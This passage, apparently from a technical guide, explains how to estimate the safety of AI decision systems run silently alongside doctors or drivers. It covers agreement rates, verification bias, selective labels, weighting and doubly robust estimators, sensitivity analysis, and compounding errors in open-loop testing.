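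The agreement rate also depends on how many cases are easy. A system that proposed sending everyone home, without looking at any data, would agree with the doctors 60% of the time. In the FDA's example of 220 people, agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5% when the share of people with the condition falls from 23% to 7%, although neither test has changed. A hospital's agreement rate might therefore improve simply because fewer seriously ill patients came in that month.

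A few disagreements may account for most of the harm. The doctors sent home 5,000 patients against the system's proposal. These patients made up 5% of the total but had 25 of the 80 heart attacks. A different system could agree with the doctors in 99.9% of 100,000 cases and still kill dozens of people, if the remaining 100 were patients with a torn aorta whom it would send home.

Some disagreements don't involve a mistake. For a patient with borderline results, one careful doctor might arrange an overnight stay and another a clinic visit the next morning. The log will record a disagreement if the system proposes one and the treating doctor chooses the other. A useful comparison is how often a second doctor, seeing the same patients, would have disagreed with the first. If two doctors agree on 88% of patients, a system that agrees with one of them on 85% is doing about as well as a second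 doctor by this measure.

### Expert review

Experts can judge whether a proposed action was acceptable, even where the operator chose differently. The FDA recommends setting the criteria for such a panel independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. For the chest-pain system, two cardiologists might each read the record as it stood when the doctor had to decide and list every acceptable action. A third would settle any differences. Asking for all acceptable actions, not just the best one, avoids penalising the system for a reasonable choice the reviewer would not have made.

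Reviewers often disagree with each other, which limits how precisely anyone can score a system against them. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system built on language models that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system ran silently on 884 notes over three months in 2025. In earlier retrospective tests, it had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. The F1 score combines the share of the system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual side effects that it finds. In the silent run, where the score also covered judgements about the cause of each side effect, it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The system's severity grades matched human review in 62% of the notes.

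The other 38% may not all be errors, because people grade such notes inconsistently. In a separate experiment, Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 research staff to label 20 notes, half of them with the system's help. They measured agreement on current severity grades with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on the other when the staff worked without help, and between 0.82 and 0.85 when they could see the system's answers.

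Their accuracy improved much less clearly. The odds that a person's labels completely matched the reference labels rose by 45%, but the accuracy of the severity grades did not change significantly. Much of the new agreement probably came from people reading the same suggestions. This is another reason to hide a silent system's outputs from reviewers, who might otherwise agree closely with one another mostly because they are repeating its suggestions.

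Removing the system's output from the file may not hide it from the reviewers. Suppose the hospital sends them only the cases in which the system and the doctor disagreed. If the file shows that the doctor admitted the patient, the reviewers can work out that the system proposed sending the patient home. Mixing in cases where the two agreed prevents this. The hospital could also remove the doctor's decision from the file, although later notes and test orders often reveal it.

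Reviewers who read the later notes will know more about admitted patients than about those who went home, because admitted patients have more tests. Ending the record at the moment of decision reduces this difference, but then reviewers can judge only whether sending a patient home was reasonable given what the doctor knew, not whether the patient went on to have a heart attack.

### Later outcomes

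For that, the hospital has to find out what happened. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) did this for a real system much like the imaginary one. The researchers derived a set of rules from 1,379 patients with chest pain and tested it on 4,770 more at six hospitals. They compared the protocol with the decisions of doctors working without it, and scored both by whether the patient turned out to be having a heart attack.

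The protocol identified 88.0% of the heart attacks and the doctors identified 87.8%. Among patients who were not having a heart attack, the protocol correctly classified about 74% and the doctors about 71%. Goldman and colleagues concluded that following the protocol would have reduced coronary care admissions among these patients by 11.5%. An agreement rate could not have shown this, because each case the protocol got right and the doctors got wrong would have counted as a disagreement.

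The protocol and the doctors each missed about 12% of the heart attacks, but they may not have missed the same ones. If they missed different patients, switching to the protocol would help those whom only the doctors missed and endanger those whom only the protocol missed, even though overall sensitivity stayed the same. An analyst has to compare the two decisions patient by patient to find out. The study also could not show how doctors would perform with the protocol's help, which Goldman and colleagues left to further research.

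Where a doctor sends a patient doesn't affect whether the patient was having a heart attack on arrival. The imaginary hospital wants to know what happens over the following 30 days, though, and its log still lacks that outcome for the 10,000 patients whom the doctors admitted but the AI would not have.

Outcomes also take time to arrive. In *Validation is not enough*, confirming whether a patient had moved to intensive care typically took 24 to 72 hours, and a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days. Doctors in Toronto may follow an infant's kidneys for several years before they know whether surgery is necessary. An analyst who closes the chest-pain log on the last day of the run will find too few heart attacks among the most recent patients, so every patient needs the same follow-up period.

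Even after 30 days, an empty entry in the log might only mean that the patient went to a different hospital or died at home. To find out, someone has to trace the patient by searching other hospitals' records or telephoning the family. Tracing 60,000 people would be expensive, so the hospital will want to choose whom to trace.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

*Verification bias* can ruin a study's results. It arises when the chance that someone checks the true answer depends on what the system or the operator decided, and the analysis ignores this. *The Goldman algorithm revisited* reports a blinded test of the 1988 protocol on 200 consecutive patients whom doctors had admitted with a suspected heart attack. The study left out the patients whom the doctors sent home, so any heart attacks among them could not count against the doctors or the protocol.

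Checking only the disagreements in a silent run can make the system look better than it is, even though those are the cases where adopting it would change something. The chest-pain hospital would then check 15,000 patients instead of 100,000. It would find the 25 heart attacks among the patients whom only the system would have admitted, but miss the 55 among those whom both would have sent home. The system would seem to have caught every known heart attack, when it had caught 25 of 80, or 31%. The hospital would also learn nothing about needless admissions among the 30,000 patients whom both would have admitted.

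Researchers who compare medical tests call a version of this shortcut *discrepant resolution*. They use a third test to settle the cases where the first two disagree, assume the first two are right wherever they agree, and correct the table. In the FDA's example of 220 people, this raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test then appears to detect 98% of the people with the condition (45 of 46), but it actually detects 86% (44 of 51). The correction can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so tossing a coin in place of the third test would also make the new test look better.

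The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by checking only the cases where the tests disagree. It recommends also applying a true reference standard to at least some of the cases where they agree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), statisticians writing about imperfect reference tests, also call this the sounder approach.

The hospital doesn't need to check every agreement. It can check a random sample, provided that it knows each patient's chance of selection. If that chance is π, each patient in the sample stands for 1/π patients. Writing y = 1 for a patient who had a heart attack and y = 0 for one who did not, the estimated total is

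Estimated heart attacks = sum of y/π over all the patients checked

Suppose the hospital traces all 5,000 patients whom the doctors sent home against the system's proposal, so π = 1. It also traces a random 5,500 of the 55,000 whom the system would also have sent home, so π = 0.1. It finds 25 heart attacks among the 5,000 and 6 in the sample. Each of the 6 counts ten times, which gives an estimate of 60 heart attacks among the 55,000 and 85 in total. The system would have admitted 25 of these 85 patients, or 29%.

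| Patients traced and method | Heart attacks counted | Share the system would have caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreements only | 25 | 100% |
| Disagreements and sample, without weights | 31 | 81% |
| Disagreements and sample, with weights | 85 | 29% |
| Everyone sent home | 80 | 31% |

Leaving out the weights is nearly as bad as leaving out the sample. The unweighted result treats 5,500 patients as the whole group of 55,000, so it counts only a tenth of the heart attacks that the system and the doctors would both have missed.

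The weighted estimate is unbiased but rough, because it depends on only six events. Another random sample might easily have contained three heart attacks, which would have put the system's share at 45%, or nine, which would have put it at 22%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Even with this uncertainty, the hospital could hardly conclude that the system catches every heart attack.

The weights are reliable only if the sample is selected properly, so a computer should draw it and the log should record each patient's chance of being included. The hospital may sample some groups more heavily, such as patients for whom the system had little confidence in its answer, as long as every patient has some chance of selection. If reviewers instead pick the agreements that look interesting, nobody can work out what the rest would have shown. Dropping all patients who can't be traced will probably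 also make both the system and the doctors look safer than they are, because someone who doesn't answer the telephone may have moved house or may have died of a heart attack.

### What published silent trials report

Few published silent trials seem to check their outputs so thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which met its inclusion criteria. The vast majority of those 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical truth in the setting where the model ran, and those checks varied greatly in completeness.

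Calculating an AUROC requires a record of which cases were positive, so every trial that reported one had some reference standard. The source of that standard matters because, if it was simply the doctor's diagnosis, any case that both the doctor and the model missed counts as a success for the model.

Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's statement that some of the trials concentrated on measures that were not clinically useful, while others "looked at the bare minimum" and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital that relies on such a trial when buying a system should ask how the researchers determined the correct answer in cases where the system and the doctors agreed. If they assumed that both were right, the trial can't show how many patients both would have missed.

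## Estimating harm when the proposed action was never taken

Even after tracing every patient its doctors sent home, the chest-pain hospital doesn't know what would have happened at home to the 10,000 patients the system proposed sending home but the doctors admitted. Any estimate of the harm the system would cause must include a figure for these patients, which depends on an assumption about how they differ from the patients whose outcomes at home are known.

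### Selective labels

Researchers met the same gap when testing risk-assessment tools for American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The tools predict whether a defendant would miss the court date or commit another crime if released. Researchers can check this prediction for released defendants, but not for those kept in jail, who had no chance to miss the court date. Outcomes recorded only when the operator chose a certain action are called *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg and colleagues and Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017.

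Released defendants are a poor sample of all defendants, because judges try to release the safest ones. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants with identical records, releases 800 and jails the 200 who seemed hostile in court. Of the 800 released, 80 miss their court date. A researcher who assumes the other 200 are no different will expect 100 missed dates if everyone is released. If the judge was right that the 200 were riskier, and half of them would have missed their date, the correct number is 180.

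The bail studies got around part of the problem with a method called *contraction*. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts, they relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing far more defendants than others. The method starts with the people a lenient judge released. In a simple example, a lenient judge and a strict one have 100 similar cases each. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 do. The researcher has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treats them as jailed. If eight of those ten missed their court date, the algorithm ends up with 80 releases and 10 missed dates, two fewer than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researcher has a recorded outcome for everyone the algorithm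 released because the lenient judge had released them too.

Using this method, the studies showed that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. However, contraction can only test the effect of making a lenient operator stricter. The algorithm never releases anyone whom the lenient judge jailed, so we can't use the comparison to learn what would happen if it did. For the same reason, contraction can't test the chest-pain system's decisions to send home 10,000 patients whom the doctors kept.

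How much the missing outcomes matter depends on how the hospital will use the system. *AI as an intervention* gives the example of a model that screens electrocardiograms (ECGs) for structural heart disease. ECGs are cheap and common, but confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so only some patients have one. If the model runs only on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered an echocardiogram, every prediction can be checked and the model may prevent some unnecessary scans. To find patients whom doctors overlook, it has to run on everyone with an ECG, and most of them have no echocardiogram to check the prediction against. The disease is not equally common in the two groups, so the share of positive predictions that are correct may differ between them.

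### Four assumptions

An analyst who uses the recorded outcomes in place of the missing ones must make four assumptions, each of which can fail in an ordinary hospital or court.

The recorded action has to mean the same thing whoever takes it, but in court data its meaning often varies even for the same judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. Of two people with "bail set" in their records, one may be at home and the other in jail. In the chest-pain log, a doctor who sends a patient home may also prescribe aspirin, book a clinic visit and explain when to come back. If the system's "send home" would only print a discharge letter, the outcomes of patients the doctors sent home reflect a safer action than the one the system proposes.

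The record must include every factor that influences both the operator's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor an *unobserved confounder* when it is missing from the record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives two examples: judges who release defendants based on private information, and loan applicants who know things about their own finances when they accept an offer. Similarly, an emergency doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating. If nobody records this, two patients can look identical in X although one is in much greater danger.

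Estimating harm also requires *overlap*, meaning that in every kind of case the operator sometimes takes the action the system proposes. Laws and hospital rules can prevent this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* mentions defendants who are ineligible for bail, whom no judge ever releases. Overlap also fails at a hospital that admits every patient with chest pain in the month after a heart operation.

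Finally, the action in one case must not change the outcome in another. Suppose two patients arrive when one monitored bed is free. Admitting the first leaves the second waiting in a corridor, where a heart attack may go unnoticed for longer. The second patient's outcome then depends on the decisions for both patients, so Y(a) no longer has a single value. If an action instead changes later inputs in the same case, estimating harm requires methods that handle sequences of decisions.

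An analyst can detect a lack of overlap by counting in the log how often the doctors sent home each kind of patient, but can't detect a missing confounder from the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a method that gives only a range of possible values for the algorithm's performance when the judge may know more than the record contains. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and that overlap is strict, meaning that the chance of observing an outcome never falls below some fixed positive level.

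### Inverse-probability weighting

If the four assumptions hold, a simple weighting will correct for the missing outcomes, much like the one the hospital used when it traced a random sample of patients. The hospital knew each patient's probability of selection because it had set them, but here the doctors made the selection by deciding whom to send home, so the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from those decisions.

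Let e(x) be the probability that the operator takes the proposed action in a case of kind x, written e(x) = P(A = S | X = x). The analyst then:

1. keeps the cases in which the operator took the proposed action, because Y(S) is known there;
2. divides each outcome by e(x), so that if doctors sent home two-thirds of a certain kind of patient, each one counts as 1.5 patients;
3. adds up the results and divides by the number of cases in the whole log.

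In symbols, with n for the number of cases and 1[A = S] equal to 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise:

Estimated harm per case = (1/n) × sum of 1[A = S] × Y / e(X)

To see why this works, take all the cases of one kind. On average, each adds

P(A = S | X) × E[Y(S) | A = S, X] / e(X)

The probability at the front cancels the e(X) in the denominator, leaving the average harm among cases in which the operator took the proposed action. If nothing outside X links the operator's choice to the outcome, this equals the quantity the analyst wants, E[Y(S) | X], the average for all cases with the same X.

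In the chest-pain example, only a heart attack at home counts as harm, so patients whom the system would admit add nothing to the estimate. The system would send home 65,000 patients. The doctors sent home 55,000 of these (84.6%), and 55 of them had heart attacks at home. If the analyst uses no information except the system's own proposal, each of the 55 gets the same weight, and the estimated total is 55 / 0.846 = 65. The doctors' decisions led to 80 heart attacks at home. On this estimate, the system would prevent 15 of them and admit 5,000 fewer patients.

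Using more of the record can change the answer. Suppose the analyst separates patients with a normal ECG from those with slight abnormalities:

| ECG | System would send home | Doctors sent home | Heart attacks at home | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 50,000 | 45,000 | 27 | 1.11 | 30 |
| Slightly abnormal | 15,000 | 10,000 | 28 | 1.50 | 42 |
| **All** | **65,000** | **55,000** | **55** | | **72** |

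The estimate rises from 65 to 72 because the doctors had admitted a larger share of the riskier group, and the cruder calculation ignored this. The system still looks safer than the doctors, but accounting for one extra fact about each patient has removed nearly half of its advantage. The analyst cannot tell from the log how much further the estimate would rise if it included everything the doctors noticed.

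### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust estimator* combines weighting with a model that predicts outcomes. For the patients whom the system would send home, the analyst fits a model m(x) of the risk of a heart attack at home, using data from the patients whom the doctors did send home. The analyst then applies the model to all 65,000, including the disputed patients, and adds up the predictions.

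The model will be wrong to some extent, and where the doctors sent patients home, the analyst can see by how much. Each error, Y − m(X), gets the same weight as before, so that it also stands for the errors in similar patients whom the doctors admitted. Adding the weighted errors to the predictions gives

Estimated harm per case = (1/n) × sum of { m(X) + 1[A = S] × (Y − m(X)) / e(X) }

Suppose a crude model predicts 1 heart attack per 1,000 patients for everyone, or 65 in total. Among the patients with normal ECGs whom the doctors sent home, it predicted 45 heart attacks and there were 27, an error of −18, or −20 after weighting. Among those with slight abnormalities, it predicted 10 and there were 28, an error of 18, or 27 after weighting. The corrected total is 65 − 20 + 27 = 72, the same as in the table, even though the model predicted the same rate for both groups.

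Suppose the model is right about both groups but the analyst has estimated the weights badly. The predictions add up to 72. The errors average zero within each group, so weighting them adds nothing and the total stays at 72. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right, apart from chance, if either the model or the weights are right. It isn't protected against a confounder that is missing from the record, because that makes both of them wrong. The model learns the risk of patients who looked well enough to send home, and the weights don't account for the reason the doctors kept the others.

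### When the operator rarely takes the proposed action

Suppose 200 of the disputed patients had a recent heart operation and the hospital's rule required the doctors to admit them all. For these patients e(x) is 0. Software may not report an error, because the weighted sum includes only patients the doctors sent home. Weighting then counts no heart attacks for the 200 patients the doctors were most worried about. The doubly robust estimator does include predictions for them, but the model was fitted to patients who had not had a recent heart operation, and there are no observed prediction errors for the 200 with which to correct it.

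A very small probability is nearly as bad. Suppose the doctors sent home one of the 200 patients, who therefore gets a weight of 200, and the true risk for such patients at home is 2%. The group should add 4 heart attacks to the total, but the estimate adds 200 if that one patient has a heart attack and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, since 2% of 200 is 4, but no single run of the experiment could produce a figure close to 4. In general, a kind of case with risk r and probability e adds about r/e to the variance, so halving the probability doubles that amount.

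Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this. A cap of 20 would limit how much one unlucky patient could distort the estimate, but the group would then contribute 0.4 heart attacks on average instead of 4, so the estimate would be more stable but would understate the harm. Analysts can also leave such patients out and report the harm for the rest. That's honest if the hospital also reports how many it left out, and if the system cannot send such patients home once it is live.

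A bolder remedy treats the operators' agreement as evidence of what the outcome would have been. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that when experts decide with the outcome in mind, it is no longer reasonable to assume that every case has some real chance of having its outcome observed, but that the experts' knowledge can partly make up for the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes the method as assuming a bad outcome for any kind of case that several decision-makers consistently reject. For the 200 patients, this would mean adding 200 heart attacks, which is far too many if their risk is 2%. The method also can't show that the system is right and the experts are wrong where the experts all agree.

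Adding more facts to X makes it easier to believe that the record contains everything that matters. But it also divides the patients into finer groups. As the record explains more of the doctors' decisions, the doctors will nearly always have made the same choice in more of these groups, which leaves less overlap to learn from.

### What the doctors knew

The weighted estimate of 65 is based on the assumption that the 10,000 disputed patients would have the same risk at home, about 1 in 1,000, as the 55,000 whom both the system and the doctors would send home. If doctors found heart attacks in 300 of the 10,000 after admission, and all 300 would also have happened at home, the system's total would be 55 + 300 = 355, more than four times the doctors' 80.

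Two hospitals could produce identical records of X, A, S and the outcomes of patients sent home, even if the right answer is 65 at one and 355 at the other. At the first, doctors admit borderline patients out of habit or fear of a lawsuit, with little regard to risk. At the second, they admit patients who look ill. A longer run wouldn't help. The estimate of 65 has a chance error of about 17 either way, and ten times as many patients would reduce that to about 5 without bringing the estimate any closer to 355.

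How well weighting works depends on why doctors treated patients with the same record differently. If the doctors differed only in temperament, or in how many beds were free, their choices were nearly random and weighting gives a good estimate. If they were responding to something they saw in the patient that was not in the record, weighting wrongly assumes that they had no such information, and so leaves out the skill that the hospital would lose by letting the system decide. Human operators' choices usually differ for both kinds of reasons.

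The hospital can record some of this knowledge by asking doctors to tick a box for "looks unwell" or write one line on the reason for admission. It would have to ask about every patient, or a random sample, because asking only about disputed patients would reveal the system's output to the doctor. The analyst could then check whether patients with a tick had been admitted more often and had fared worse. The answers won't capture everything doctors notice, and the weighted estimate will still leave out the rest.

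### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can still set limits on the total under the system without assuming anything about the disputed patients. The total is 55 if none of the 10,000 would have had a heart attack at home, and 10,055 if all of them would have. The true figure for these patients lies in this range whatever the doctors knew, but the range is so wide that the system could be safer than the doctors or more than a hundred times as dangerous.

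A weak assumption can raise the lower end. If the doctors' judgement is at all informative, the patients they admitted would have been at least as likely to have a heart attack at home as those they sent home on the same proposal. There would then be at least 10 heart attacks among the disputed patients and at least 65 in total, so the best estimate from weighting becomes the minimum.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Let k be the disputed patients' risk at home divided by that of the patients whom both would send home. The system's total is then 55 + 10k.

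| k | Heart attacks among the 10,000 | Total under the system |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 65 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 80 |
| 5 | 50 | 105 |
| 7.5 | 75 | 130 |
| 30 | 300 | 355 |

The system and the doctors are equal when k is 2.5, which means that 25 of the 10,000, or one in 400, would have had a heart attack at home. The hospital now only has to decide whether the risk is above or below one in 400, rather than guess the exact risk.

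Evidence from the log suggests that k is above the break-even value. The doctors sent home 5,000 patients whom the system would have admitted, and their rate was 5 per 1,000, or k = 5, even though the doctors had judged them to be at low risk. For the system to be safer than the doctors, the 10,000 patients whom the doctors admitted and the system would have sent home would have to be at less than half that risk. This is possible, since the system judged the 5,000 to be dangerous and the 10,000 safe, and it may be good at this. But it would have to be much better than the doctors at judging both groups.

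Research from real hospitals gives another check. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* reports that emergency departments mistakenly sent home 2.1% to 4.6% of heart-attack patients. If the 80 heart attacks in the example are a similar share of the total, there were about 1,660 to 3,730 more among the 40,000 patients whom the doctors admitted. The system breaks even only if it would have sent home no more than 25 of those heart-attack patients, or at most 1.5%. The protocol that Goldman and colleagues tested in 1988 missed about 12% of heart attacks. At that rate, the system would have sent home roughly 200 to 450. The comparison is loose, because those studies counted heart attacks that were already under way and the hospital counts heart attacks over 30 days, but it makes 300 look far more plausible than 25.

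The result also depends on whether the hospital's plan sets an absolute limit or compares the system with the doctors. This plan set only an absolute limit of 2 heart attacks per 1,000 patients whom the system would send home, which is 130 for 65,000 patients. The system would pass with a k of up to 7.5. For any k between 2.5 and 7.5, the plan would therefore approve a system that causes more heart attacks at home than the doctors do.

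Some hospitals might accept that in return for fewer admissions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an approach that assigns costs to decisions, such as the cost to society of holding someone in jail, as well as to final outcomes. If the system's total is 355, it saves 5,000 admissions but leads to 275 more heart attacks at home than the doctors' decisions do, or about one more for every 18 patients spared a stay. If the total is 65, it both saves the admissions and prevents heart attacks. The hospital needs a rough estimate of k before it can weigh heart attacks against admissions.

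### Differences between operators

Doctors vary in how readily they send patients home, and a hospital can use the variation to recover some of the missing outcomes. Take the 65,000 patients whom the system would send home. Suppose the rota assigns each of them to a doctor by chance, half to stricter doctors and half to more lenient ones:

| Doctors | Patients seen | Sent home | Heart attacks at home |
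|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter half | 32,500 | 26,000 | 20 |
| More lenient half | 32,500 | 29,000 | 35 |

Patients were assigned to doctors at random, so the lenient doctors' patients are a fair sample of all 65,000. If every doctor had been as lenient, about 58,000 patients would have gone home and about 70 would have had heart attacks. Only 7,000 patients would then lack an outcome, so the worst-case range narrows from 55–10,055 to 70–7,070. The system can match the doctors' 80 only if at most 10 of those 7,000 patients (1.4 per 1,000) would have had a heart attack at home.

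In the table, the lenient doctors sent home 3,000 more patients than the strict ones, with 15 more heart attacks, or 5 per 1,000. If they sent home everyone a strict doctor would have, plus these 3,000, then 5 per 1,000 is the risk for borderline patients. The 7,000 patients whom even lenient doctors admit are presumably at higher risk, but even at the borderline rate they would add 35 heart attacks and bring the system's total to 105. Because these heart attack counts are small, the true borderline rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 per 1,000.

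Economists call the assignment of doctors in this example an *instrument*, meaning that it shifts the decision but has no other effect on the outcome. The assignment can fail to be a valid instrument. If senior doctors are more lenient and also take the sickest patients, the two groups of patients are no longer alike. If lenient doctors are more careful to arrange a clinic visit, their patients do better at home for a reason unrelated to leniency.

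Calculating the borderline rate also requires assuming *monotonicity*, which means that a lenient operator would release everyone whom a strict one would. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) examines what further assumptions are needed to predict the effects of imposing a new policy on judges, such as a quota for releases. In at least one of the settings it analyses, monotonicity does not narrow the range of possible answers. The paper proposes instead assuming a limit on how often judges would disagree about the same defendant. It computes the resulting range with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. In some courts several judges decide the same case, so researchers can measure how often they disagree. A hospital could get a similar figure by giving the same patient files to several doctors.

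Differences between doctors, however large, cannot be used to estimate the harm of sending home patients whom every doctor admits. In the example there may be up to 7,000 such patients, and a system that proposes to send them home is proposing something no doctor in the hospital has tried with them.

### Proxy outcomes

A *proxy outcome* is one that the hospital can observe in every patient and that correlates with the outcome it can't observe. The heart attacks found in 300 of the disputed patients after admission are a proxy for the heart attacks those patients would have had at home.

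The 300 could be too high or too low. Hospital patients have repeated blood tests, which detect small heart attacks that would have gone unnoticed at home and might never have been counted. But hospital treatment may have prevented heart attacks that patients would have had at home, and those are missing from the 300. The analyst can't tell from the log which error is larger.

In this example, the system breaks even at 25, so it is more dangerous than the doctors if more than 25 of the 300, about one in twelve, would also have happened at home. Even if nine out of ten were too small to count, the total would be 85. A proxy too rough to give a trustworthy estimate can still show whether the system is above or below the break-even point.

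If the hospital had instead found only 20 heart attacks after admitting the 10,000, the proxy would have been much less conclusive. A total of 75 looks slightly better than 80, but the order would reverse if treatment had prevented just a handful of heart attacks.

Other fields have their own proxies. A prisoner who is refused parole still goes free when the sentence ends, and their behavior after release gives some idea of what they would have done if released earlier. The proxy is imperfect because the person is older by then and has spent longer in prison.

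### The case for off-policy estimation, and against it

All these calculations are forms of off-policy estimation, which judges one decision-maker by data that another produced. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi et al.) calls for much wider use of it in medicine. Because randomised trials are expensive, the paper argues that developers should get as much as they can from existing data before starting one. It describes off-policy methods as largely unknown or not broadly accepted in medicine, despite their value in measuring whether a model would improve patients' outcomes. An AUROC can't measure that, because it covers only how well a model predicts, not what anyone does with the prediction. The paper also warns that off-policy methods depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and that analysts need to check how sensitive the results are to them.

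Another reason to use these methods is that a hospital has to make assumptions even without them. A manager who sees 85% agreement and decides that the system is about as safe as the doctors has guessed about the disputed patients without noticing. The formula 55 + 10k at least shows where the guess comes in. A hospital can also use one log to compare twenty versions of a system, discard those that would do badly under any reasonable assumption, and spend its money on testing the two or three that remain.

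The strongest case for weighting is an operator whose reasons are fully recorded. If the operator is older software and the log contains all its inputs, it can't have acted on information the analyst lacks. But software that follows fixed rules always treats identical cases identically, so there is no overlap wherever the new system disagrees with it. To create overlap, the old software would have to choose at random some of the time, with probabilities that the log records. A company that uses such software to choose which article to show a reader can easily arrange this. Weighting is then well justified, because the analyst knows e(x) exactly and the choice was random.

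The case against off-policy estimation is strong in hospitals, which can't normally let chance decide whether to send home a patient whom the doctor wants to admit. The methods produce a precise number whether or not their assumptions hold, and a reader who sees "65 against 80" may never ask about the 10,000 patients behind it. The estimates also tend to err in the system's favour, because doctors mostly avoid the proposed action when they see a danger. The cases in which they took that action are therefore safer than average, and weighting extends their good results to the rest.

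That bias makes a bad result much more informative than a good one. If the chest-pain system had come out worse than the doctors even at k = 1, the hospital could have rejected it with some confidence, because accounting for what the doctors knew would mostly have made it look worse. With 300 heart attacks already found among the disputed patients, the hospital has good reason to keep the system from sending such patients home unless a doctor agrees. If the evidence had been more evenly balanced, the hospital would have needed a randomised trial of the disputed cases to find out whether the system's decisions were better than the doctors'.

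## Testing actions that would have changed what happened next

The chest-pain system makes one proposal for each patient, whereas an automated driving system makes many every second. If the driving system were in control, each proposal would change the car's position and speed at the next one. In a silent run, the driver determines both, so the system's next input always comes from a car that the driver has kept on the road.

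This kind of testing is *open loop*, meaning that the system's actions don't affect the inputs it receives next, as they would in *closed-loop* testing. The difference also matters in medicine when treatment continues over time. Suppose a silent system proposes far too much insulin at two o'clock, but a nurse gives the right dose. At three o'clock, the system makes its next proposal for a patient whose blood sugar is normal. It is never tested on the dangerously low blood sugar its own dose would have caused. The log lacks the outcome of the two o'clock proposal and every situation that would have followed from it.

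### A late brake that leaves no trace

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the driver sees a stationary van 30 metres ahead. The driver brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The car stops after 25 metres, 5 metres short of the van.

The silent system would have braked half a second later. The car would have travelled another 10 metres in that time, which would have moved its stopping point from 5 metres short of the van to 5 metres past the back of it. The car would have hit the van at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h).

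At the moment when the system proposes braking, the real car and the car it would have been driving are in different situations:

| Half a second after the driver brakes | Real car | Car driven by the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed | 16 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Distance to the van | 21 m | 20 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 16 m | 25 m |

The log contains only the real car's figures. From these, an analyst would find that the car could have stopped with 5 metres to spare from where it was when the system proposed braking. Comparing the two braking times would reveal the half-second delay, but the analyst would still have to work out the last column to know that the delay would have caused a crash.

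Sometimes the log doesn't even contain the delay. Suppose the system brakes when the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed, falls to one second. The driver brakes when it is 1.5 seconds. If the driver hadn't braked, the system would have braked half a second later, which would have been too late. Because the driver does brake, the time to collision never falls below 1.1 seconds, so the system never proposes braking. The log shows that the driver braked, the system didn't propose braking, and nobody was hurt. The log would be the same if the driver had braked for a shadow and the system had correctly ignored it.

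The driver also hides errors that are harmless one at a time but add up. Suppose a system steers 2 centimetres too far left every tenth of a second and doesn't correct itself. In the silent run, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each proposal starts from the middle and is wrong by only 2 centimetres. If the system were steering, the car would be a metre off course after five seconds and probably over the line.

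### How fast errors can add up

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage such errors can do in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to act by copying an operator's recorded decisions. Their result also applies to a silent log, because in both cases the system's errors are measured only in situations the operator got into.

Let e be the average chance per step that the system's action differs from the operator's in those situations, and let T be the number of steps. If the system drives instead of the operator, the expected number of extra steps the car spends off the road is at most of order eT².

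Until the system makes its first mistake, the car is where the operator would have taken it, so e is the right error rate. The system has T chances to make that first mistake, each with a probability of about e. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere the operator never went, where the measured error rate doesn't apply. In the worst case, it stays off the road for all the remaining steps, which may be nearly T. Multiplying T chances by e and by up to T bad steps gives eT².

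If the system instead recovers from each mistake within about one step, each mistake costs about 1. There are about eT mistakes, so the total cost is of order eT.

If e = 0.001 and T = 100, the system agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time and a run lasts ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The limit is 10 steps off the road per run if the system can't recover, and about 0.1 if it can. The actual average can be lower than 10. If mistakes happen at random and the car never gets back on the road, about 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, and the average over all runs is 4.9 steps off the road. That is still about 49 times the average for a system that recovers, even though both systems would agree with the driver equally often.

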